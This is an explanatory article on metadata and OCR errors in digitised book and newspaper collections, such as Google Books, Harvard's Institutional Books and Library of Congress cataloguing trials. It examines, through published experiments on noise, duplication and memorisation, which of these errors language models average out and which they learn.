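In January 2022, members of the American Dialect Society's mailing list were still collecting examples of dating errors in Google Books. O'Toole (2022), in *Google Books dating error category*, described dates in which a nine had become a zero, such as 1803 for 1893, and suspected that someone had entered them while scanning the books. Another member, Fred Shapiro, had again found periodicals listed under the date of their first issue. Wikipedia's *Google Books and Metadata Errors* warns its editors that the metadata is often flawed.

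In 2024, 404 Media found AI-written books in Google Books. Google did not remove the books that 404 Media flagged, and did not say whether it had a policy on filtering out such books.

### Dates in Institutional Books

Google also scanned the books in Harvard's Institutional Books dataset, but the errors Nunberg found do not necessarily carry over to it. The dates that Cargnelutti and colleagues used originally came from Harvard Library, one of the libraries whose catalogues were right in Nunberg's test of ten books.

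The main problem in Institutional Books is missing dates. Only 729,604 of the 1,075,899 records (67.81%) had a date the team could use. They rejected a date if:

- it contained a character that was not a number, such as "18uu" for an unknown year in the 1800s
- it was blank or 9999
- it belonged to a periodical or other continuing publication
- the cataloguer had marked it as not coded

The rule on periodicals avoids one of the errors in Google Books. A periodical's record usually gives the years in which the whole run appeared, so it doesn't show when a single bound volume was published.

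These rules check the form of a date but not whether it is true. They catch 9999 because no book comes from that year, but a placeholder such as 1899 would pass, and it would be hard to notice because 393,878 of the usable dates fall between 1880 and 1910. The team note that the nature of the dates varies from record to record. A developer who wants only old texts, perhaps to train a historical language model, has to trust the usable dates and either discard the third of the collection without them or date it some other way.

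### A million generated subjects

Subject headings were even scarcer than dates, appearing in only 43% of the records, and were too inconsistent to show what each book was about. To train a subject classifier, the team matched 86,830 different headings to 20 classes from the Library of Congress's classification scheme, such as law, medicine and music. The classifier then labelled 1,004,511 volumes using only each volume's title, author, year and language, plus a cataloguer's general note if there was one.

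This is little information, and titles can be misleading. For example, it would be hard to classify the Mae West biography from its title without knowing who Mae West was.

As the team warn, the classifier's score of 978 out of 1,000 on test records measures only agreement with existing labels. If a cataloguer had put a book in the wrong class and the classifier did the same, the match would count as a success. Even if every existing label were correct, an error rate of 2.2% would mean about 22,000 mislabelled volumes. With only 1,000 test records, the number could easily be anywhere from 15,000 to 33,000.

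The real number may be higher still, because the test records were not typical of the collection. All of them had a subject heading that the team could match to one of the 20 classes, but most books have no heading. The classifier was also less confident in its predictions on the whole collection. Its confidence averaged 0.991 out of 1 on the test records, while the class averages on the whole collection ranged from 0.82 for general works to 0.95 for medicine.

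A lower confidence score does not prove that a label is wrong. But the classifier's confidence averaged 0.825 on the 22 test records it got wrong, about the same as its average for all the books it labelled as general works, so it would be sensible to check that class first. The separate "_src" and "_gen" fields let a developer use only the labels that came from cataloguers.

### Trials at the Library of Congress

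The Library of Congress has tested automatic cataloguing more directly, by comparing software with its own cataloguers' work. The library wanted help with uncatalogued e-books and set aside an initial $250,000, according to *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, 2026).

The Library of Congress's *Exploring Computational Description* summarises the first trial, which ran from 2022 to 2023. A contractor trained and tested five kinds of model on about 23,000 e-books that already had catalogue records. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the existing record. The models were correct more than 95% of the time on identifiers such as ISBNs, authors' names and titles, but less than 30% of the time on genre.

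This difference makes sense because a title is printed in the book, and the software only has to find and copy it. A genre or subject may not appear anywhere in the text, so the software has to work it out from the contents. The library also has a very large number of subject headings, and most occurred only once in the trial's data, which gives a model almost no examples to learn from.

Across both trials, the Library of Congress puts accuracy at around 85% for identifiers, authors and titles, but at 50% or less for subjects, genre and dates. The result for dates is surprising, since they are usually printed in the book too. One reason may be that a book can contain several years and the software has to pick out the publication date, which also caused trouble with *London of To-day*. These errors occurred even though the trials used e-books, whose text should be far cleaner than the OCR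 of an old book.

The second trial, from 2023 to 2024, used large language models to produce complete catalogue records from whole e-books. The Library of Congress' *Toward Piloting Computational Description* reports that a model by the French company Mistral AI gave the best results for every field after extra training on 1,570 of the library's records. On 400 other records, accuracy approached or exceeded 80% for most fields but was lower for subjects.

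Cataloguers also reviewed the suggested subjects by hand and left about 250 comments on the ones they judged wrong. Most of these errors were much harder to spot than those in Nunberg's post, such as *Moby Dick* classified under "Computers". Some headings were too broad because they lacked a place name, others named a place that did not cover the whole book, and others had their parts in the wrong order.

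The project team gave two reasons why the scores could be too high. The language models' original training data might have included the library's records. Many of the e-books also came from a programme in which the library catalogues a book before publication and the publisher prints the catalogue entry inside it, so a model could have copied the answer. Books from the 19th century have no such entry. However, the main measure counted only exact matches, so an answer that differed only in punctuation was marked wrong.

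Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret for subjects, because human cataloguers often choose the same ones less than half the time, according to the presentation. That figure is for detailed headings, and cataloguers would probably agree much more often on the 20 broad classes in Institutional Books. Their disagreement is still another reason for caution when a classifier's "accuracy" means agreement with a single existing label.

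*Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress* reports scores of up to 99% for titles and authors but below 50% for subjects and genre. The threshold for running without people was 95%, and the library concluded that no current tool was good enough to work unattended. OCLC, which runs a catalogue shared by libraries worldwide, has since introduced software that suggests subject headings and class numbers, and cataloguers decide whether to use them, according to Information Today Europe's *OCLC introduces new AI tools to make cataloging faster and smarter*. The million subject labels in Institutional Books did not go through this kind of review.

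### From misread letters to wrong languages

People, suppliers and classifiers introduce metadata errors. Bad OCR can too, when software works out a book's metadata from its scanned text.

The Harvard catalogue gives at most one language per book, and none for 72,673 volumes, so Cargnelutti and colleagues also detected languages from the OCR text. They cut each book into pieces of up to 768 characters and used a program that recognises a language by its typical three-letter sequences. A misread letter can change up to three of these sequences. If "house" is misread as "houfe", for example, "ous" and "use" become "ouf" and "ufe". One error in a long passage makes little difference, but in a short or badly garbled piece the errors can outweigh the correct sequences.

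OCRoscope uses the failure of language detection on badly recognised text to score OCR quality. In cataloguing, the same failure puts the wrong language in the record.

The language detected for a whole book rarely differed from the one in the catalogue. Detection was less reliable for smaller pieces of text. The catalogue lists 241 languages, while the program found 379 in the text. Some of the extra languages are real, since books contain quotations and translations. But the team found that languages with fewer than 1,000 tokens in a book were probably noise, and left them out of its statistics.

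Language detection can also correct the catalogue. One book catalogued as Latin turned out to be about 61% French and 38% Latin, apparently because it prints a translation alongside the original. For Greek, the catalogue is more reliable, because the program has trouble telling ancient from modern Greek, while a cataloguer who knows the book can tell which it is. The team advise users to compare the catalogued and detected languages.

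A wrong language can cause a wrong subject, because the subject classifier's input includes the results of language detection. Garbled text could therefore affect a book's subject even though the classifier never processes the text itself. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it is probably rare for whole books, given how closely the two language fields agree.

### How Du Bois's name disappeared

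A clearer example comes from Newspaper Navigator, a dataset of pictures and headlines that software cut from 16.3 million pages of Chronicling America, the Library of Congress's newspaper collection. In *Compounded Mediation* (2021), the dataset's creator, Benjamin Lee, traced one photograph of the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois through the whole process. He found it on four pages from Black newspapers of 1910, with the caption "W. E. B. DU BOIS, PH. D."

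The OCR text of the caption has at least one character wrong on each of the four pages, so an exact search for the name would miss all of them. The library's search page partly makes up for this by also returning approximate matches.

Next, a model drew a box around each picture, and the dataset used the OCR text inside the box as the picture's description. On two pages, both from the newspaper *The Broad Ax*, the box cut through the caption. The software left out any word that extended beyond the edge, which removed the entire caption and left only stray characters that the OCR program had produced from the photograph. The other two descriptions contain enough of the name for an approximate search to find them, but no keyword search, exact or approximate, will find the pictures from *The Broad Ax*.

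Much the same happened with the headline of the accompanying article, which ends with Du Bois's name. The name is missing from three of the four extracted headlines, although the model's confidence in every headline box was above 98%. Lee tried larger boxes, but they included words from neighbouring articles.

A Newspaper Navigator user who saw one of these descriptions would have no reason to think a name was missing. The records link back to the full page, so a user can correct the error, but only if they already suspect it.

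The model also made errors in labelling types of picture, sometimes identifying crossword puzzles as maps with more than 90% confidence. Lee thinks the likely cause is a shortage of examples. The training data contained 27,868 headlines but only 215 maps, and 79 of those came from the volunteers who had done most of the original labelling of pictures. The number of maps in the dataset also depends on the confidence threshold a user chooses, with about 207,000 at 90% and 754,000 at 50%. All the training pages dated from the First World War, and the model was less accurate on 19th-century pages.

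### Captions written by a model

Newer projects generate the descriptions from scratch. Of the 22.6 million pictures that the Institutional Data Initiative cut from the Harvard books, 18.5 million have a caption by GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI. According to *Institutional Books — Visual Elements* (Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026), the model received the picture, the OCR text of the page around it and the language to write in.

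The model received the page text to help with unclear pictures, with instructions to use it only if it clearly related to what the picture showed. This did not always work. One "picture" was a finger caught in the scan while someone held the book open. The page was about the soroban, a Japanese abacus, and the caption describes a person demonstrating one, with details of its beads and central beam.

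Several steps had to go wrong to produce this caption. The detection model treated the finger as a picture, and the classifier did not recognise it as a scanning accident, so it was not excluded from captioning. The language model then based its description on the text. The caption is fluent and fits the subject of the book, so nothing in it suggests a mistake. An OCR misreading could presumably get into a caption in the same way.

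Mendez and colleagues say that a later filter removed most captions of this kind by discarding pictures that the detection model was less sure about. They did not measure how many of the remaining captions are accurate, and are still looking for a good way to do so. They found that 1.5% of captions, or roughly 280,000, did not appear to be in the language they had asked for, but this figure is uncertain because language detection is less reliable on short texts. The dataset also includes the probabilities that the captioning model assigned to its own words, but these show how predictable a caption was, not whether it matches the picture.

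The dataset marks the captions as experimental by adding "_exp" to the field name, but the team had already used them to correct another field. The classifier had labelled too many pictures as music, so the team kept that label only if the classifier's confidence was at least 0.99 or the caption contained a musical term. This changed the label of 12,502 pictures. The team acknowledge that some captions of real music contain no musical terms, so a genuine score with a vague caption could lose its label.

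## Which errors a model averages out and which it learns

A model in pretraining gets only text, so it can learn only from how often each token follows a given stretch of text. Those frequencies largely determine whether correct examples outweigh an error or the model learns to reproduce it.

### Why a model copies frequencies

At each position in the training text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then calculates a penalty called the loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave the token that actually follows. The loss is close to 0 when q is close to 1, and about 4.6 when q is 0.01.

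Imagine that the words "one and the" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed 90 times by "same" and ten times by the misreading "fame". If the model gives "same" a probability of q and "fame" the remaining 1 − q, its average loss is

loss = −0.9 × ln(q) − 0.1 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when q is 0.9. It rises to 0.47 when q is 0.99, because the ten cases of "fame" add far more to the loss. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the file, even if the file is wrong.

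The same reasoning works for any mixture of correct and corrupted text. Let x be the context, meaning the text so far, and w a possible next token. The model approaches this distribution:

p(w|x) = (1 − a(x)) · p_clean(w|x) + a(x) · p_noise(w|x)

Here p_clean(w|x) is how often w follows x in correct text, p_noise(w|x) is how often it does so in corrupted text, and a(x) is the share of occurrences of x that come from corrupted text.

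This share can be very different from c, the share of corrupted text in the whole corpus. If P_clean(x) and P_noise(x) are the frequencies of x in the two kinds of text, then

a(x) = c · P_noise(x) / (c · P_noise(x) + (1 − c) · P_clean(x))

In a corpus where 1% of the text is corrupted, a(x), the share of a context's occurrences that are in corrupted text, is also 1% if the context is equally common in corrupted and correct text. It is about 50% if the context is 100 times as common in corrupted text, and 100% if the context never occurs in correct text, however clean the rest of the corpus is. A collection's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

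Real models only approximate these frequencies. A model has far fewer parameters than there are possible contexts, so its predictions for one context also depend on what it has learned from similar ones. If a context occurs only once or twice in the corpus, what the model has learned from similar contexts can easily outweigh the counts.

### A common word, the long s and a phrase with no rival

Suppose a common word occurs a million times, and the OCR misreads it 2% of the time in 200 different ways, all equally often. That makes 20,000 misreadings but only 100 of each, so each wrong form accounts for 0.01% of the occurrences and the correct word for 98%. The model averages these errors out, meaning that a program that always picks the model's most probable word will never print one of them.

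Many programs pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, and such a program would still print a misreading about one time in 50. The rate after clean text should be lower, because scattered errors cluster in bad scans and a(x) is smaller when the context looks like a good scan.

Misreading the long s is a systematic error, so a model can learn it. Suppose the OCR turns the letter into an f 90% of the time in 18th-century books, though the true rate varies with the program and the scan. In the digitised books, "fame" then usually follows "one and the". If modern text outnumbers the old books by 99 to 1, "fame" follows that phrase only 0.9% of the time across the corpus. But the model's context includes everything earlier on the page. After a paragraph containing "houfe" and "moft", nearly all the matching text comes from old print, and the share of "fame" returns to about 90%.

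A general model can therefore learn both spellings, writing "same" in modern prose and "fame" in prose that resembles an 18th-century scan. Someone who writes to it in modern English may never see the error. A historical language model with a cut-off date of 1800 would have no modern prose to learn from, so it would normally use the misread spelling.

The last case is a phrase that exists only as an error, such as "vegetative electron microscopy". Apart from articles about the mistake, hardly any text contains the words "vegetative electron", so a(x) is close to 100% when a prompt includes them. This holds even if the phrase makes up less than a billionth of the corpus, because no correct phrase competes with it.

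The phrase is much less likely to appear unprompted, because many other words follow "vegetative" in correct text, such as "state", "growth" and "cells". Testing a model with general questions could miss an error like this completely, while prompting it with the first two words would reveal the error at once.

### Random tokens in a separate pile

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on OpenWebText, about eight billion tokens of web pages. They appended blocks of random tokens that made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. About 100 of the tokens occurred more often than the rest, as in real gibberish from the web.

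The noise did little damage. Loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the training data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. A larger version of the model, with 774 million parameters, reached a loss of 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without it. The models trained with noise did slightly better on text from Wikipedia and arXiv.

Ru and colleagues explain this with the same kind of mixture, plus the assumption that no context occurs in both clean text and noise. Under that assumption, a(x) is 0 throughout the clean text and 1 throughout the gibberish, so the noise can only do harm by using up some of the model's capacity. They prove that below a certain share of noise, even this trade isn't worth making, and the model that is best for the mixture is the one that is best for clean text. The threshold is

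c = k · p_n / (p_c + k · p_n)

In this formula, p_c and p_n are the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean text gives to a clean token and a noise token. k is the probability the model loses on clean tokens for each unit it gains on noise. Random noise contains almost nothing to learn, so k is large and the threshold is higher than for learnable noise.

Ru and colleagues also tried noise from a narrow part of the vocabulary, which is easier to predict. It raised the loss on clean text less than the other noise did, but the loss did not capture all the damage. On four text classification tasks, the model trained with this noise was on average about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the clean model when used with a simple linear classifier. With a slightly more complex classifier, there was no drop.

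### Wrong tokens among right ones

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put the noise inside the text. They wanted to add data quality to the Chinchilla scaling law, an established formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Their version is

L = A / N^α + B / (D^β · Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Q the quality of the data, from just above 0 to 1. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters, and the other letters are constants to fit by experiment.

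Q is the share of text samples they left unchanged. In each of the other samples, they swapped half the tokens for random ones, so a Q of 0.5 means about a quarter of all tokens were wrong. They trained a small eight-layer model 63 times on web text, with three dataset sizes, seven levels of Q and three runs of each combination. The table gives the average loss on clean text for four of the seven levels.

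| Wrong tokens | 0.1 billion training tokens | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Q = 1) | 4.40 | 3.82 | 3.58 |
| About 5% (Q = 0.9) | 4.46 | 3.84 | 3.59 |
| About 12.5% (Q = 0.75) | 4.54 | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| About 25% (Q = 0.5) | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.67 |

More data made up for a lot of noise. Training on a billion tokens, a quarter of them wrong, gave a much lower loss than training on 100 million clean ones.

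Subramanyam and colleagues give the effective size of a corpus as D × Q^(γ/β), where D is its size in tokens and Q is its quality. They estimated γ at 0.401 and β at 0.396, so γ/β is almost exactly 1 and effective size falls in proportion to quality. A corpus with half its samples damaged was therefore worth about half as many tokens, as if the damaged samples had been thrown away. They concluded that effective size shrinks more slowly than quality because γ is below 1, but in their formula the rate depends on γ/β, not on γ alone.

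They also ran a translation experiment that blanked out half the tokens in each damaged sample instead of replacing them with wrong ones. γ/β was about 0.7, and the damaged samples kept some value. This may mean that missing words do less harm than wrong ones, although the two experiments differ in other ways. Each used only one size of model, so neither shows whether larger models handle noise better.

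### How far this noise resembles OCR errors

The random blocks that Ru and colleagues used imitate an illegible newspaper page in an otherwise good corpus fairly well, but not OCR errors in general. Most OCR errors occur within readable sentences, where clean and corrupted text share the same contexts.

The swapped tokens are closer to real digitisation errors. They make up as much as a quarter of the text, which covers even ECCO, where about one word in four is wrong. But a random token is unrelated to the word it replaces, while "houfe" keeps four of the five letters of "house", so the real error probably preserves more information. Random replacements are also as scattered as errors can be, and the two studies provide very little evidence about systematic errors, which averaging handles worst.

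In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) added two other kinds of damage, shuffled tokens and corrupted spans. They suggest that a model trained from scratch learns to predict corrupted tokens from earlier corrupted ones. A short warm-up on artificial sequences weakened this tendency and lowered the loss on clean text. If they are right, models treat damaged text as a separate context, as assumed in the long s example.

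### Errors that follow a rule

The closest test of systematic against scattered errors uses mathematics problems. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, put each of 5,000 generated problems in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, each wrong solution contained an error picked at random from about a dozen possibilities. In the other, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type followed a single false rule.

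A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability and spread the rest over the possible wrong ones. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, slightly better than copying. Smaller models showed no such advantage. When the errors followed a single false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, slightly under 50% because the solutions differed in length. The pattern was similar in models of up to three billion parameters.

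The difference is larger when the models write their own solutions. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve 500 test problems, the one trained on random errors got 52.8% right and the one trained on the false rule got 35.5%. Random errors split their half of the probability among many wrong solutions, so the correct one is often the most probable even if the model has no overall preference for correct solutions.

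When the consistent error was more common than the correct solution, the models usually gave the error a higher probability. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were wrong. A long s misread 90% of the time would be well past the point where the error becomes more common than the correct reading.

Krestnikov repeated the test with Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in half of the text. The models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, which is no better than chance. These substitutions are a good proxy for fluent errors that recur.

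The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in a solution. It did slightly worse than the correct answer, and Krestnikov could not fully explain why. The experiment also used small models and mostly artificial data, but it supports the main prediction of the mixture formula, that consistency keeps an error from being averaged out.

### The cost of broken words

Misread words also use more tokens, because they often split into fragments. The increase depends on the vocabulary, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming that correct text averages 1.25 tokens per word, the benchmark that Cargnelutti and colleagues used, and that a misread word takes three. Text with 5% of its words wrong then needs about 7% more tokens, and text with a quarter wrong needs 35% more. At the higher rate, a developer training on a fixed number of tokens would cover about a quarter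 fewer pages, and each passage that the model processes at once would contain less of the book.

The model also learns less about the correct word, because each "houfe" is one fewer example of how writers use "house". Frequent systematic errors may cause less of this loss. TypewriterLM's developers built their vocabulary from the scanned text, and in such a vocabulary a common enough misreading could get its own token, though it would take a place that a real word could have had.

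Fragments may cause another problem, because they tend to come from a small part of the vocabulary, such as single letters and digits. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, found that noise from a small set of tokens can make training diverge, so that the loss rises sharply and does not recover. They argue that Ru and colleagues missed this because the noise in that study came from the whole vocabulary.

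With 55% noise, a model of 540 million parameters diverged more often as the set of noise tokens got smaller. Deeper models were more sensitive. One with 35 layers diverged in 15% of its runs with only 5% noise, made from five different tokens. OCR fragments are more varied than these noise tokens and not truly random, so the risk from scanned books is probably lower. Developers would also notice if a model diverged.

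### Copies of one scan

Averaging works only if the correct examples outnumber the wrong ones, and duplicates can change the count. Suppose a rare surname appears once in each of five books and the OCR misreads it in one, so the wrong form has a share of 20%. If the corpus contains 16 copies of the misread scan and one of each of the others, it has 16 wrong examples and four correct ones. The share of the wrong form is then 80%, even though the extra copies add no evidence about the name.

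Removing duplicates solves only part of the problem. Developers commonly remove passages of 50 or more tokens that match exactly, but two OCR versions of the same page differ by a few words, so both can remain in the training data.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much such near-copies contribute to memorisation. They inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens into books, ten times each, and continued training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on those books. Then they tested how well the model's loss distinguished these passages from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.87 for ten near-copies with four tokens changed in each, and 0.59 for a single copy.

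Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile, a widely used training corpus, had at least one near-copy that differed by four or fewer tokens. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), a near-copy with 10% of its text changed has 60% to 80% of an exact copy's effect on memorisation.

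Near-copies of a text can weaken or reinforce the effect of OCR errors on a model. If two libraries scan the same book and their software makes different mistakes, most words appear correctly in both copies and each misreading in only one, so the second scan helps the model average out the errors in the first. If the printed type causes the error, as with the long s, every scan tends to repeat it, and more copies reinforce it.

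### How many repetitions a rare string needs

In the most useful experiment on this question, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and other texts into a training corpus between 0 and 256 times each, choosing the number of copies at random. They then trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

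The larger model trained on the smaller corpus showed measurable memorisation of Wikipedia passages at four copies, with a lower loss on them than on passages it had not been trained on. It began to reproduce the passages word for word only at around 16 copies. At 16 copies it could also fill in a missing detail in a biography almost every time if the prompt contained the rest. For some test questions, memorisation was detectable after a single copy.

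At the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker in the 500-billion-token corpus than in the 100-billion-token one, and stronger in the eight-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. If the number of copies needed grew in proportion to the corpus, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 1,600 in ten trillion. That extrapolation is crude, because Wei and colleagues compared corpora only a factor of five apart in size, and larger models would need fewer copies. But it suggests that a very large general model is unlikely to memorise a misread phrase from one book, and that a library notice Google scanned 21,056 times is probably at risk of being memorised.

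The final model did not memorise the inserted texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. A model could therefore learn more of the errors in scanned books added late in training.

The number of copies in the training data does not fully explain which passages a model reproduces. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To? (2026)* examined 1,767 texts that the model Comma had written without a prompt and that each contained at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from its training data. In the median case, the first 50 tokens of the copied passage occurred 25 times in the training data, but in 18% of cases they occurred only once. The chance of copying any particular string that occurs once is still tiny, far below 18%, because such strings vastly outnumber repeated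 ones.

Models seem to memorise unusual wording more easily. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the samples that a small model memorised best contained extremely rare tokens. Given a single token, the model could reproduce an entire sequence of Japanese words that was one of 260,000 mostly English samples. *Memory Dial* (2026) seems to find that rare sequences are harder to memorise than frequent ones, but common text is easier to predict even without memorisation, and results for rare sequences improved the most when the researchers increased the pressure to memorise. The mixture formula also explains why the Japanese sequence was easier to reproduce, since no other text in the corpus followed its first token. A garbled string from a bad scan can be easier to reproduce for the same reason, although the model would output it only if a prompt happened to contain its beginning.

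A model probably doesn't remember most isolated errors in facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that if 20% of birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, a model straight out of pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The same should apply to a price or a date that appears in a single book. Whether or not the OCR reads it correctly, the model is unlikely to remember it, and if asked, will probably give a plausible figure that isn't in the book.

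## Training experiments with clean and noisy text

The most direct way to measure how much OCR errors harm a language model is to train on the same texts twice, once from machine transcriptions and once from human ones. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report a test of this kind in *Introducing talkie*. They trained the historical language model talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so a person or a machine had to transcribe all of this text from paper.

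The developers compared models trained on three versions of the same texts: the raw output of conventional OCR, that output cleaned with simple pattern-matching rules, and a human transcription. On average across 63 evaluations, models trained on raw OCR reached 30% of the "learning efficiency" of those trained on human transcriptions, and models trained on cleaned OCR reached 68%.

One sample page of the raw text, from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, has "everytliinff" for "everything" and "Emerald Cit4" for "Emerald City". It has stray symbols throughout, about a third of its words are damaged, and several are missing. Levine and colleagues chose it as an example of a messy transcription, so the average page in the test was probably cleaner.

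Pattern-matching rules can delete runs of symbols, but they can't correct "everytliinff" to "everything" unless somebody writes a rule for that string. Even so, they recovered more than half of the lost efficiency. This suggests that much of the harm came from easily recognised rubbish, and less from misread letters inside words.

### What 30% efficiency means

Levine and colleagues use the term "learning efficiency" in their chart but do not define it. In their text, they write that, for the same amount of compute (the calculation used in training), the models trained on raw OCR achieve 30% of the "performance" of the others. They also round 68% up to 70% in the text.

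The figure can hardly mean 30% of the test score. If the model trained on human transcriptions scored 50%, 30% of that would be 15%, but a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options gets about 25%.

More likely, it is a ratio of compute. On this reading, a model trained on raw OCR ends up about as good as one trained on human transcriptions with 30% of the compute. To match a model trained on human transcriptions with the same compute, it would need about 3.3 times as much, or 1.5 times if the OCR were cleaned. If the same ratio held for talkie's whole corpus, 260 billion tokens of raw OCR would be equivalent to about 78 billion tokens of human transcription, or about 177 billion after cleaning. This reading fits the name, and the developers say they are building a better OCR system to "maximize the compute efficiency" of later models.

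The figure could also be a share of the improvement over guessing. If the model trained on human transcriptions scored 50% on the four-option test, the others would score 32.5% and 42%. That would be a much worse result, because models improve slowly with compute, and using 3.3 times less compute normally lowers their scores by far less.

### What the developers leave out

Levine and colleagues describe the experiment in one paragraph and one chart. They don't give the OCR error rate, the model sizes, the amount of training text or the names of the 63 evaluations. Without the error rate, readers can't tell whether 30% is typical of scanned books or only of very bad scans.

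People have mostly transcribed well-known books, so the test's human transcriptions may include few newspapers or tables. Transcribers also tend to leave out running heads, page numbers and library stamps, while OCR keeps them. Some of the gap between the two versions could come from this extra text, which simple rules remove well.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues report that talkie's corpus uses both the text and the metadata of Institutional Books. It is unknown whether any of those books were in the OCR experiment. In April 2026, talkie's developers promised a more detailed account in the coming months and a larger model that summer. No fuller account of the OCR experiment seems to have appeared by early December.

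Talkie's developers published a second comparison, between talkie and a "modern twin" with the same architecture and training compute but trained on web text instead of old print. The twin did better on average, although the two were similar on core language understanding and numeracy. When the developers dropped questions that made no sense from the viewpoint of 1930, the gap on knowledge tests roughly halved. They suspect that poor OCR and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

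The comparison with the twin doesn't reveal how much of the gap is due to OCR, because the two training sets differ in nearly everything else. Style alone makes a measurable difference. Luo and colleagues tested several models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and then on 2,048 of its questions rewritten in the prose of the 1800s. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, dropped from 48.2% to 41.2%, while their TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Talkie barely changed. A historical model can therefore lose several points on a modern test even if its training data has no OCR errors. The three-way OCR experiment avoids this problem because all its models learned from the same books.

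### Earlier tests on small models and language tools

Before anyone trained large models on scanned books, researchers mostly asked whether existing software could cope with OCR text. *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks* (van Strien, Beelen and colleagues, 2020) found that several tools did worse on documents with low-quality OCR, including programs that split text into sentences and dependency parsers, which work out how the words in a sentence relate.

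Related studies have measured the decline. According to a review in *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025), Hamdi and colleagues tested software that finds the names of people and places. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false names, fell from 90% to 50% as the CER rose from 2% to 30%. De Oliveira and colleagues found that document search began to get worse at a WER of 5%. Even so, Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, interpret the literature as showing that OCR text is often good enough for such tasks.

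Todorov and Colavizza studied how OCR errors affect training, rather than finished tools. They trained each model from scratch on both the OCR output and the corrected version of texts from two OCR correction competitions.

| Language | Documents | Characters | Mean CER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 150 | 0.7 million | 28.6% | 53.6% |
| English | 963 | 6.6 million | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| French | 3,993 | 10.6 million | 6.4% | 19.3% |
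| German | 10,032 | 15.9 million | 24.0% | 81.3% |

The German error rates cover only the 1,738 documents whose two versions lined up properly, so they are a rough guide to the rest.

The six models ranged from a simple count of which words occur together to BERT and ALBERT, which are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. All of them represent a word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. To compare two models, Todorov and Colavizza took each word that appeared in both versions of a corpus, found the words with the most similar lists in each model, and measured the share that matched. If five of the ten closest words match, the overlap is 0.5.

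OCR errors reduced the overlap in every language. For the best French models, more than 80% of neighbours overlapped when each word's neighbourhood was the closest 5% of the vocabulary. The German models reached that level only when the neighbourhood was widened to 55%, where a high overlap is easy to reach. The simpler models usually did better than BERT and ALBERT, except in German.

Todorov and Colavizza's comparison favours the simpler models. Before training the simpler models, they removed words that occurred fewer than five times, which would have deleted most scattered misreadings. BERT and ALBERT had no such filter, so their training text still contained the misreadings, split into fragments.

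The measure also shows only that two models differ, not that one is worse. Two models trained on the same clean text would differ somewhat too, because training starts from random values, and the study doesn't report by how much. The four corpora together contain about 34 million characters, roughly 1/30,000 the size of talkie's corpus. The result shows that OCR errors can change what a small model learns about words, but not how much a large model loses.

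### Errors in the prompt

OCR errors can also reach a model after training, when a user gives it a scanned document to read. These errors affect one answer, and a better copy of the document removes them. Van Strien and colleagues tested tools on errors of this kind, and *MultiOCR-QA* tested models on them. Errors in the training data affect the model's parameters, so they can lower its performance even on a clean question.

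Piryani and colleagues collected about 60,000 questions on historical texts in English, French and German. A language model had written most of the questions from the corrected versions of the texts. The researchers then gave six finished models, with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters in most cases, either the corrected passage or the raw OCR, and counted how often the response contained the reference answer. The largest version of Qwen-2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got these results:

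| Language | Mean CER of the raw OCR | Corrected passage | Raw OCR passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.9% | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| French | 5.2% | 57.6% | 46.1% |
| German | 28.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |

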